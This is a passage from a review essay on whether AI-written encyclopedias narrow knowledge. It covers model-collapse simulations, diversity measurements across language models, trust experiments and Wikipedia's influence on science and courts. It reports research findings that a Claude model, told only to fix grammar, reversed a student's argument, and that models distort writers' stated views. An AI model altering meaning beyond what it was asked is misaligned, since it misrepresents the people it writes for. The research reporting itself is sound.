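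They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with views on four social and political questions from Reddit. Another copy acted as an authority that summarized the group's views and reported them back. On every question, the group ended up close to one extreme. Unlike in a scientific dispute, however, no new evidence entered the discussion. AI models playing people may also defer to an authority more readily than people do.

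The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations from a single year and measured the variety of concepts in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. By their main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times a new version of the model replaced an old one. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the heaviest users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant drop. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. People's messages to a chatbot are also only a rough guide to their beliefs.

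In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine a related loop in which people also learn from one another. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, and everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The "learning gap" is the distance between that belief and the average of the original evidence. If the evidence averages 70 and the group settles on 73, the gap is 3.

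The effect of a single AI system on this gap depends on how quickly it updates. A system that updates slowly can reduce the gap across a wide range of societies if its developers weight people's views suitably, but one that updates quickly can't do so reliably because it keeps relearning beliefs it has just influenced. Giving a minority's views extra weight in training helps when the groups are moderately separate but can backfire when they rarely talk to each other. Using separate systems for separate topics reduced the gap in every case studied. By this reasoning, an encyclopedia that one global model constantly revises from the latest online discussion is riskier than a set of specialist works that change slowly, although slow updating has its own drawbacks when the evidence changes.

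### Several models instead of one

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using several models instead of one could reduce narrowing. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it up again as the next round's training data. They scored each group on how well its models predicted real Wikipedia text.

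A single model did best at first because it had all the text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. A group of four models had the best average score over the ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text, but then improved. With larger models, the best group size over ten rounds rose from four to 16. Adding 10% real text in each round reduced the differences but left the pattern much the same.

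The experiment supports having a variety of AI writers, but it has two limitations. Hodel and West measured how well their models predicted Wikipedia text, not whether they preserved minority views. They also made their models different by training them on separate texts, whereas commercial models train on many of the same web pages. Given the correlations that Kohli found, encyclopedias from four AI companies would probably provide less variety than Hodel and West's four models did.

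### Whether people keep learning

An encyclopedia also needs people who know enough to correct it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which people who study a problem for their own benefit also add a little to public knowledge. For instance, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution on a public forum. If an AI agent fixes the bug instead, the programmer is better off, but nobody posts the solution.

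General knowledge in this model goes out of date unless people keep renewing it. If AI advice is accurate enough, and people respond by studying much less, the shared stock of knowledge can fall below a tipping point. Learning then becomes less worthwhile, which shrinks the stock further until it disappears. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave society better off than very accurate AI. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the implied policy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

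*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that making AI deliberately imprecise would be politically infeasible in most cases. It also objects that the collapse depends on how sharply people cut back their learning, which nobody measured for the model, and on the increasingly doubtful assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. According to the Stone Center's summary, collapse would be less likely if AI could create such knowledge, but public knowledge would still erode unless AI's contributions were very large.

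The model is more encouraging for encyclopedias. In it, the harm comes from personal advice that replaces study, while better pooling of what people know always helps. An encyclopedia pools knowledge, so an AI system that gathered scattered findings into good articles could help. The danger would be that volunteers and specialists stopped writing because the articles seemed finished.

Other work also suggests that the outcome depends on what people do when AI fails them. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, find that the effect on welfare depends on how severe model collapse is and how much incentive people have to do the work without AI. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying may not make a population better informed, because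 copiers depend on others to keep checking the facts. The paradox persisted when people could also copy from an AI system, but disappeared when those whose copied answer failed then learned for themselves.

### The case for convergence

Agreement among texts is often good. If a hundred textbooks all say that vaccines don't cause autism, they agree because the evidence is strong, and one more that disagreed would add variety but no knowledge. Under Kish's formula, shared errors are a loss but shared correct answers are not. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which criticizes AI's effect on variety, accepts that similar output is not a problem in itself but becomes one when a few models distribute most of what people learn.

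A common account can also make a debate more productive. An encyclopedia could standardize the facts of a dispute and still leave the conclusion open. Two cosmologists who accept the same table of measurements can argue about why the measurements disagree, while two who trust different tables first have to argue about which table is right.

AI writing may also help minority positions. Peterson's simulation discounts only ideas from the middle of the curve, but an LLM can make unusual ideas easier to find by translating a Russian conference paper, for example, or writing a clear introduction to a theory with too few supporters to get a textbook contract. If AI equally reduced the effort of finding rare and common knowledge, the discount that drives the collapse in Peterson's simulation would disappear.

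In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend relying on a single system, using the example of employers that all rank job applicants with the same algorithm. They concede that many different algorithms gather more information than one algorithm of equal quality. But they argue that a single system combining all those algorithms could do at least as well as using them separately, though they are unsure whether building one is practical. They conclude that the usual objections are weaker than critics suppose. Other research on hiring is mixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that a more accurate algorithm can produce worse results overall once every employer uses it, while *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk in the type of market it studied.

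When a system combines answers from several models, the method it uses affects whether it keeps the correct ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority answer was right for only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An encyclopedia that printed only the majority answer would often have dropped a correct minority one. Printing every answer would have included a correct one for nearly every question, but readers would have had to pick it out from the wrong ones.

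### Telling good convergence from bad

Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how often sources are wrong when they all agree. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Their agreement was still informative, since they were wrong far more often when they disagreed, but it justified much less confidence than agreement among nine independent models would.

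The right answer in a live scientific dispute isn't yet known, so the best available comparison is with specialists' views. Convergence among AI-written accounts is probably good if it follows new evidence that has brought specialists closer together, and bad if specialists remain as divided as before. Researchers could check this for the Hubble tension by comparing AI articles with polls of physicists every year. If the articles increasingly attributed the tension to supernova errors while the polls stayed split, the cause would be how AI systems write and copy, rather than the astronomy.

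Specialists who read the same AI summaries might come to agree for the same bad reason, which would make polls of them less useful over time. To reduce this problem, researchers could train a model only on text from before an old dispute ended, have it write many articles on the question, and check whether the positions the articles agreed on turned out to be right.

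## Measurements of the range of claims AI models make

In Peterson's simulation of knowledge collapse, AI did serious harm only if it left out a large part of what people know. Several teams have since tried to measure how much real models leave out. They collect many answers on the same topic and estimate how much their content differs. Other researchers have examined whether essays and research topics become more alike when people use AI.

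### How to count claims

Epistemic diversity is the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of texts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured it in four steps:

1. They gave a model 200 differently worded requests about one topic, such as a request for an essay on democracy.
2. Another model split the answers into separate claims.
3. Software grouped the claims that mean the same, treating two claims as equivalent if each implied the other.
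4. They calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity of the groups, a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a sample.

If p is the share of all claims that fall into a group, the formula is

Hill-Shannon diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The calculation multiplies each claim's share by the natural logarithm of that share, adds up the results, drops the minus sign and raises e (about 2.718) to that power. This gives an "effective number" of claims. A score of 3 means the texts are as varied as if they contained three equally common claims.

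Suppose 100 articles about a dispute each support one of four positions, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The Shannon entropy of these shares, using natural logarithms, is 1.28, and e to the power 1.28 is about 3.6, so there are about 3.6 effective positions. If the shares are 85%, 10%, 4% and 1%, the entropy is 0.54 and the effective number is about 1.7. A simple count would give four in both cases, even though readers of the second set would mostly see the leading position.

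Sample size also affects the score. A model with a wide range makes many rare claims, which a small sample tends to miss, so comparing samples of equal size makes a repetitive model look better than it is. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how completely each sample represented what the model would say, and cut the samples to the same level of completeness.

### Results for 27 models

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. They used 155 topics, most of them people and events from 12 countries, and obtained 1.7 million responses containing 70 million claims. For comparison, they analyzed up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic in the same way.

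| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Typical model, from memory | 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Web search | 3,110 |

Newer models generally made a wider range of claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5's score was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. This is evidence against the idea that the range is steadily narrowing, at least up to 2025.

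Every model still scored below web search, which was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results were a less complete sample than the models' answers. But the search results came from dozens of websites, and any single encyclopedia, including one written by people, might score lower than that. The gap therefore doesn't show that an AI encyclopedia would cover less than Wikipedia.

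Retrieval increased the number of effective claims by about 656, or 70%, compared with the same models without retrieval. The increase was larger for topics from the United States than for those from many other countries, probably because Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the US. Countries with more varied search results tended to have larger increases (a correlation of 0.73). Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of retrieval could disappear if AI-written pages come to dominate the web.

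Larger models produced a narrower range of claims. A medium-sized model had 910 effective claims, while small models had about 219 more and large ones 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same material. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models, so this result presumably comes from the other three families. If it holds more widely, a developer who picks a larger model for its accuracy may get a narrower range of claims.

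The team also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages, for topics from eight countries. For five countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more, and for none did they reflect the local-language articles significantly more. This is partly expected, since all the questions were in English. Models could similarly leave out a scientific position argued mainly in Chinese or Russian journals, though the study did not test this.

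### Counting only valid answers

A model can make its answers more varied by inventing things. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, therefore counted only valid answers and measured how much of the available range they covered. They had ten models write about well-known members of various professions and compared the names with Wikipedia's lists. Together, the models mentioned 2% to 24% of the people listed, depending on the profession. They named about 6% of the listed physicists, most often Einstein.

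The percentages are low partly because the lists are long. A set of 100 answers that name one physicist each can't cover more than 100 people. But the models also repeated answers when many alternatives existed. When Kirsten and colleagues asked several models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they got only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs are known.

Models can often list more than their ordinary answers contain. Across ten separate answers to the same request, a model named on average between two and four different people. Every model named more when the researchers asked for several people at once or kept asking for someone else. Similarly, an encyclopedia system that asks a model for an article on a dispute might miss positions that the model could list on request. But asking for more also produced more errors. When the researchers kept asking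 for new names, 22% of the attempts added no valid one, and some models produced many invalid names. In a scientific dispute, a model repeatedly asked for further positions might start to give some that no specialist holds.

### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared whole answers instead of separate claims. The researchers had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then measured the similarity of the answers with embeddings, as the Cornell audit did to compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

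Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even if their ideas differ, as when one metaphor calls time a river and another calls it a thief. Using the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated requests as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline.

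Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85% called time a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9 by Wright and colleagues' formula. It is hard to judge how narrow this range is, because people have been comparing time to a river since ancient Greece and neither team knows how often people today would do so. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to write metaphors, but dropped the results because they suspected that most of the submissions came from LLMs.

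As in the audits of Grokipedia, texts that disagree can have high similarity scores. Wright and colleagues point out that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial have a similarity of 0.94. When they applied Jiang and colleagues' method to their own data, the differences due to retrieval and model size disappeared, along with most of the improvement over time. The two teams may therefore have reached different conclusions about whether models are becoming more varied largely because they measured different things.

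### People who write with AI

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let a random 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they liked and had the other 45 write without an LLM. About half of the first group used it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without an LLM, which would be the difference between, say, 20% and 34%. The heavy users' essays were also more alike, and the heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them as the others were.

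People who used the model only lightly, for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of people who had no access to it. Participants chose how much to use the model, so it is uncertain how much of the difference it caused. Those without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write.

A second experiment avoided this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using comments from human experts. The students had revised the same drafts themselves, and their changes went in many directions. The models' changes were larger and mostly went in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude model asked to correct the grammar changed this to say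 that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

A neutral tone is less of a fault in an encyclopedia than in an opinion essay. But specialists also use LLMs to edit the papers and reviews that encyclopedias rely on to describe a dispute. If the edits soften or reverse some authors' conclusions, the published literature will show less disagreement than there is. LLMs may also be changing peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues found that LLM-written reviews for a machine-learning conference put less weight than human ones on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce or scale up the work.

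### Whether research topics are narrowing

The most widely discussed evidence that AI narrows science comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* later appeared in *Nature*. They analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and found that research using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other research. Papers that built on the same AI study also cited one another 22% less often. The most likely reason is that AI methods work best where data are plentiful, so researchers who use them concentrate on the same problems.

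This is weak evidence about AI writing, because most of the AI in the study was older machine learning used to analyze data. AI can also have the opposite effect. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. A tool that supplies missing data can evidently draw researchers toward neglected topics.

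*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 to see whether the variety of topics changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but that decline began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

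The variety of topics in health and life sciences seemed to fall faster after 2022, as it would if LLMs were narrowing research, but much of the decline came from standard passages about licenses, data sharing and authors' roles that journals had increasingly added to papers. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, the trend was much closer to flat. Their method is coarse, however. Two randomly chosen papers share almost no vocabulary, so the average would hardly change if every paper on the Hubble tension began to favor the same explanation.

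Scientists may now read and cite a slightly broader range of work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024 and identified probable LLM users from the wording of their abstracts. After scientists began using LLMs, they became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and no more famous than before. When Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing, people who arrived from Bing at the preprint site arXiv opened books 26.3% more often, compared with people who came from Google.

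Kusumegi and colleagues caution that they have not shown that LLMs caused these changes. Individual scientists can also read more widely while the field as a whole narrows, if the same tools point them all to the same unfamiliar papers. Yan and Ni (2026) report less encouraging results in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*. Papers that seemed to involve more AI-assisted writing had tended to cite a wider range of fields, but this link weakened substantially after 2023. Their classifier for AI-assisted writing also gave scores to papers from before 2023, when few authors could have used ChatGPT, so it must partly measure writing style. None of this research is clear evidence that LLMs have narrowed the topics scientists study.

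### What the measures miss

A false claim raises Hill-Shannon diversity as much as a true one. If a model always answered that vaccines don't cause autism, its score on that question would be 1. If it said the opposite 10% of the time, the score would rise to about 1.4. Kirsten and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only valid answers, but when a question is still disputed, someone would first have to decide which minority positions are valid.

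The formula also ignores how much support each position has. Suppose specialists are split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on a question. A set of articles with the same split would score 3.6, but one that gave all four positions equal shares would score 4. Articles that swapped the shares of the most and least popular positions would also score 3.6. Training a model to maximize its score would therefore push it toward false balance.

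Few of the topics in these studies are disputed among experts. Wright and colleagues' list includes K-pop, Napoleon and the Berlin Wall, and its closest topic to a contested scientific question is the impact of climate change. Much of the variety in claims about such topics could come from details such as dates and names, which a model could vary between answers while still giving the same verdict on a dispute every time.

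Readers of an encyclopedia also see one article, not 200 answers. Suppose a model presents just one of four positions in each answer, choosing them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If 100 people asked it about the dispute, they would almost certainly see all four positions between them. If an encyclopedia published one of the answers, all its readers would see the same position, with a 10% chance that it was the one the model gives least often. A model that wrote the same article every time would seem much less varied, but if the article described all four positions in proportion to their support, every reader would get a fair account.

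## Experiments on what readers trust and believe

Researchers can study whether readers believe an encyclopedia article about a dispute in three ways. The simplest is to ask people how much they trust the text. Researchers can also observe reliance, meaning what people do with the text, such as repeating its wording in their own work, or measure whether reading it changes their opinions. These methods can give different results. For example, a student who rates an article four out of five for trustworthiness may still check it against a textbook, and someone who claims to distrust Grokipedia may repeat a fact from it a month later.

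The experiments described here mostly used uncontroversial facts, health advice or political questions. None had people read Grokipedia or an AI-written article on a question that divides scientists, so their results apply to such articles only by analogy.

### Layout and authorship

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues tested whether text seems more credible when it looks like an encyclopedia article. They recruited 606 English speakers online and randomly assigned each one of three layouts: a Wikipedia page, a ChatGPT window or plain text. Everyone read four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two were the openings of Wikipedia articles, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote the other two. The layout did not depend on the source, so some people read ChatGPT's text on what looked like a Wikipedia page.

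Layout made no measurable difference. The median rating for trustworthiness was 4.25 out of 5 in all three layouts. Authorship didn't affect ratings of trustworthiness or competence either, but readers found ChatGPT's texts clearer (a median of 4.5, compared with 4.33 for Wikipedia's) and slightly more engaging. They also read ChatGPT's texts a little faster and made no more mistakes on the comprehension questions.

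Huschens and colleagues conclude that people find ChatGPT's text as credible as human text even when they know where it came from. The design doesn't quite support this, because the layout was the only hint of who had written a text, and participants may have ignored it. The researchers had also removed the links and references from Wikipedia's texts, which are one of the usual reasons people trust an encyclopedia. All the texts were free of major errors, so the high ratings were deserved.

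The finding on clarity may matter more for scientific disputes. A text can be clear because it explains something well or because it leaves out complications. Many models in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests left out doses and age limits when summarizing drug trials, and readers could easily find such a summary clearer than an accurate one.

Huschens and colleagues asked participants for ratings immediately after reading and warn that credibility can change over time. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss described a "sleeper effect", in which people come to believe messages from untrustworthy sources more as they forget the source. If the effect applies to encyclopedias, readers who doubt a claim because it comes from Grokipedia could come to believe it as they forget where they read it.

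### References, real and false

Encyclopedia articles normally have references, and Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how much references add to trust. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI-written answers to nine search queries. Most of the queries were about policy, but one was about how often adults need vaccines and another was about the harmful effects of climate change. Every group read the same text, with different additions or a different presentation. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average of these ratings was the trust score, from 1 to 7.

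| Version of the answer | Trust, compared with the plain AI answer |
|---|---|
| With clickable references | +0.091 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.043 |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 |
| With colors marking certain and uncertain statements | −0.157 |

References raised trust by about a tenth of a point. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken link or an irrelevant page, and trust did not measurably fall. Their conclusion that references increase trust even when they are wrong goes a little too far, because the other references in those answers were genuine. For the irrelevant pages, the estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the whole gain from references. Still, the experiment suggests that most readers would not notice an error like Grokipedia's citation of a 2017 article for a death in 2021.

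References had no significant effect on trust in the answers about vaccines and climate change. Trust in the climate answer was already higher than in any other, which may have left less room for it to rise.

Apparent approval from other users had a larger effect on trust than references did. Some participants saw a line stating what percentage of users had found the information helpful, but the percentage was random. Trust was 0.213 points lower when the percentage was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95. Grokipedia's "Fact-checked by Grok" label could have a similar effect, though Li and Aral did not test anything like it.

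The evidence that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is weak. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the groups by computer, a gap of at least 0.043 appeared 27% of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference in trust. But people were less willing to share an answer with a friend when they believed AI had written it, and the evidence for that difference is stronger.

Li and Aral also recorded how long people spent on the AI answers. People who trusted the answers more spent slightly less time on them. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less, out of roughly 50 seconds on the page. Trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time, so trust ratings are evidently a poor guide to how carefully someone reads.

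### Telling readers that a claim is uncertain

The colored highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment is the part most relevant to scientific disagreement. Statements with valid references were highlighted in green, and those for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online were in orange. Participants learned that orange meant Google had found content that probably differed from the statement, or had found nothing relevant. Some answers had both colors and others only orange.

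On average, highlighting lowered trust in the answers on both vaccines and climate change. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.338 points lower than those with both colors. This gap is more than twice the average effect of highlighting, so the orange-only answers probably account for most of the drop in trust.

Lower trust is the right response when the evidence on a claim conflicts. But participants rated the whole answer, so the scores can't show whether they doubted only the orange sentences or the source as well. An encyclopedia reader who becomes less sure what causes the Hubble tension has learned something true, but one who decides that the article is unreliable may turn to another that hides the dispute. A publisher that judged its articles by readers' trust ratings would have a reason to remove caveats.

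The orange marking also covered both conflicting evidence and missing evidence, which an encyclopedia should keep apart. A sentence explaining who disagrees and why might reduce trust less than a patch of color. To find out, researchers could give people two versions of an article on the Hubble tension, one of which leaves out the dispute, and ask them how cosmologists divide on its cause and whether they would use the encyclopedia again. An article could do well on only one of these questions. Koehler asked something like the first in an experiment on comments from opposing experts, and Li and Aral's trust scores come closer to the second.

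### Guessing who wrote a text

Readers often have to guess whether AI wrote something, and most are bad at it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested 69 people with machine learning backgrounds, most of whom had or were working toward a doctorate. The participants read summaries of research papers in three versions: the original, one written from the paper by a small Llama model, and the original as edited by that model.

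About half the participants had to guess which version they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, and random guessing would have been right in about 33. They mistook 20 of the 33 fully AI-written summaries for human work, and one reader attributed such a summary to "a well educated researcher". Another took the lack of results in a human-written summary as a sign of AI writing.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research in which people who used LLMs every day for writing identified AI-generated nonfiction with high accuracy. Untrained readers in other studies were correct about half the time, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

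Dibia also looked at when readers raise the suspicion themselves, using 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. An LLM scored the reviews, and 4.4% suggested that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that category had only 37 critical reviews. Nobody established which books AI had written, so some suspicions may have been wrong. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation. A detailed, well-organized article would give such readers little reason for suspicion, even if it misreported a scientific dispute.

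### Telling readers who wrote a text

The other participants in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment knew which version they were reading. This changed their trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Version of the summary | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew the authorship gave the AI-edited summaries the highest ratings for trust and clarity, and preferred them when they saw all three versions together. Readers who had to guess trusted the AI-edited summaries least, though with so few participants, the differences between summaries within each group could be due to chance. Disclosure raised trust in the human-written and AI-edited summaries but hardly changed it for the AI-written ones. Perhaps being asked to look for signs of AI made the guessers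 suspicious of all the summaries.

Disclosing AI use usually reduces trust instead. Akpinar and colleagues and Dibia both cite 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people and organizations that disclosed using AI lost trust. The loss was smaller among participants with a positive view of AI. That may partly explain the contrast with Akpinar and colleagues' results, because everyone in their sample had used LLMs. People may also judge an author more harshly than a text. In another study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, disclosure did not change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, but they considered its creator less qualified.

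An author label can affect trust separately from the text. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 142 people read answers to health questions, some written by professionals and some by an LLM, and labeled some of the answers with the wrong author. Participants trusted the LLM's answers more than the professionals'. But they also trusted answers labeled as human more than answers labeled as AI, regardless of who had written them. If these two preferences add up, readers would most trust an article that AI wrote and a human signed. They would have reason to trust it if the signer had checked the article, but they can't know that from the label alone.

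According to Dibia, earlier research found that people rate AI-written text lower when they believe it is mixed with human-written text. Everything on Grokipedia comes from Grok, whereas a Wikipedia reader who hears that some articles contain AI text can't easily tell which ones. AI text could therefore reduce trust in Wikipedia more than in Grokipedia, even if Wikipedia contains far less of it.

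### Wikipedia's effect on scientists

Many professionals rely on encyclopedias, regardless of whether they would say in a survey that they trust them. In a 2009 study of junior doctors, 70% consulted Wikipedia for medical information in a given week. Scientists rarely acknowledge using it, and by one estimate only 0.01% of papers cite it. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) therefore looked for Wikipedia's influence in the wording of papers.

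Researchers paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. In January 2015 the researchers uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. They then used software to compare the vocabulary of each article with that of papers published in 50 chemistry journals during the six months before the upload and during a six-month period that began three months after it. A similarity of 100% would mean that an article and a paper used the same words in the same proportions.

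The effect is the change for the uploaded articles minus the change for those held back:

0.041 − (−0.077) = 0.118 percentage points

The papers became slightly less similar to the articles that nobody could read, as the language of chemistry drifted, but slightly more similar to the uploaded ones. Thompson and Hanley calculate that an uploaded article changed about one meaningful word in 830, or four to five words in a typical paper. They roughly estimate that each article altered about 400,000 words of scientific writing across all the papers it affected.

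Wording changed in the introductions, results and conclusions of papers, with no clear effect on abstracts or methods. Chemists seem to have used Wikipedia to put their work in context, though the study followed papers too briefly to detect an influence on how they planned experiments. Scientists usually describe the state of a dispute in a paper's introduction. If an AI encyclopedia wrongly presented a question as settled and researchers repeated the error there, later encyclopedias could cite their papers as expert opinion, making the sourcing circular.

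Papers cited in the uploaded articles later received about 21% more citations than those cited in the articles held back, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second round, with 45 articles on econometrics, attracted too few readers to show whether the articles had an effect.

The experiment doesn't show that Wikipedia changed what any chemist believed. The topics, such as the synthesis of hydrastine, were textbook material. A chemist who disagreed with an article might still have picked up its vocabulary.

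### Wikipedia's effect on judges

Court cases more closely resemble a scientific dispute, because the two sides argue for different conclusions. Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022), in *Trial by Internet*, ran a similar experiment in Ireland, where Wikipedia had hardly any articles on court decisions. Law students and faculty at Maynooth University wrote 154 articles on Irish Supreme Court cases. They published half in 2019 and 2020 and held back the rest, according to Irish Legal News' *Wikipedia articles influencing decision-making of Irish judges*.

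The judges, who didn't know about the experiment, began citing the cases with published articles more often than the others. They also discussed those cases in terms similar to the students'. The increase in citations was larger in the High Court and mostly absent in the appeal courts, according to MIT CSAIL's summary, *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*. The researchers suspect that judges and clerks with heavier workloads find Wikipedia more convenient.

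The effect was strongest for cases that supported the argument the judge was making, which suggests that judges used the articles to back up their reasoning. The experiment didn't test whether any case would have ended differently. Scientists who favor one side of a dispute might similarly take from an encyclopedia the references that help their argument.

The experiment compared having an article with having none, so it is better evidence about omission than about slant. If the same thing happens in science, a theory that AI encyclopedias leave out would get fewer citations, and its supporters would find it harder to show later that the theory deserved an article.

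### Changes in opinion

AI can make an argument more persuasive without anyone intending it to. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people in the United Kingdom write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph from the writer's own text, bullet points or numerical rating of the issue. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time.

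About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs in the main study without knowing which involved AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI versions 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and the writers of those versions 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. These differences were roughly half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from. In a further test with 8,798 readers, AI-assisted text was more persuasive the more the AI had distorted the writer's views.

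Writers who had seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points with AI, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. If an AI encyclopedia had the same effect on two sides of a scientific dispute, a weak case would sound nearly as assured as a strong one. Readers could then think the sides were more evenly matched than they are, even if the article gave each the right amount of space.

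The paragraphs in this study were openly political opinions, which readers can discount as one person's view. People read an encyclopedia article for information, and nobody tells them if it is slanted.

Most readers have probably never formed an opinion on, say, whether early dark energy explains the Hubble tension, so an article about it has no earlier view to overcome. A slanted article on a scientific dispute might therefore change opinions more easily than a political paragraph does, but Röttger and colleagues did not test reference articles.

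## AI-written textbooks and lessons: trials and reported failures

Readers who distrust an encyclopedia article can look elsewhere, but pupils mostly have to use the textbook their school chose, and few know enough about the subject to notice a mistake in it. Exams may also reward the textbook's version. If a physics textbook says that measurement errors cause the Hubble tension, a pupil who correctly writes that cosmologists disagree about the cause could lose a mark.

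AI can rewrite a text that experts have already checked, for instance in simpler words, or write the content itself, as when a teacher asks a chatbot for lecture notes. When rewriting a textbook, it starts with an account of each dispute and may lose part of it, while writing new content also requires it to work out what specialists think.

South Korea's "AI digital textbooks", introduced in March 2025 for mathematics, English and computing, are a poor test of AI writing because publishers prepared the lessons and the government approved them. The AI tracked pupils' progress, chose exercises and answered questions. In August 2025, after complaints from teachers and parents, the National Assembly downgraded the books from official textbooks to supplementary material.

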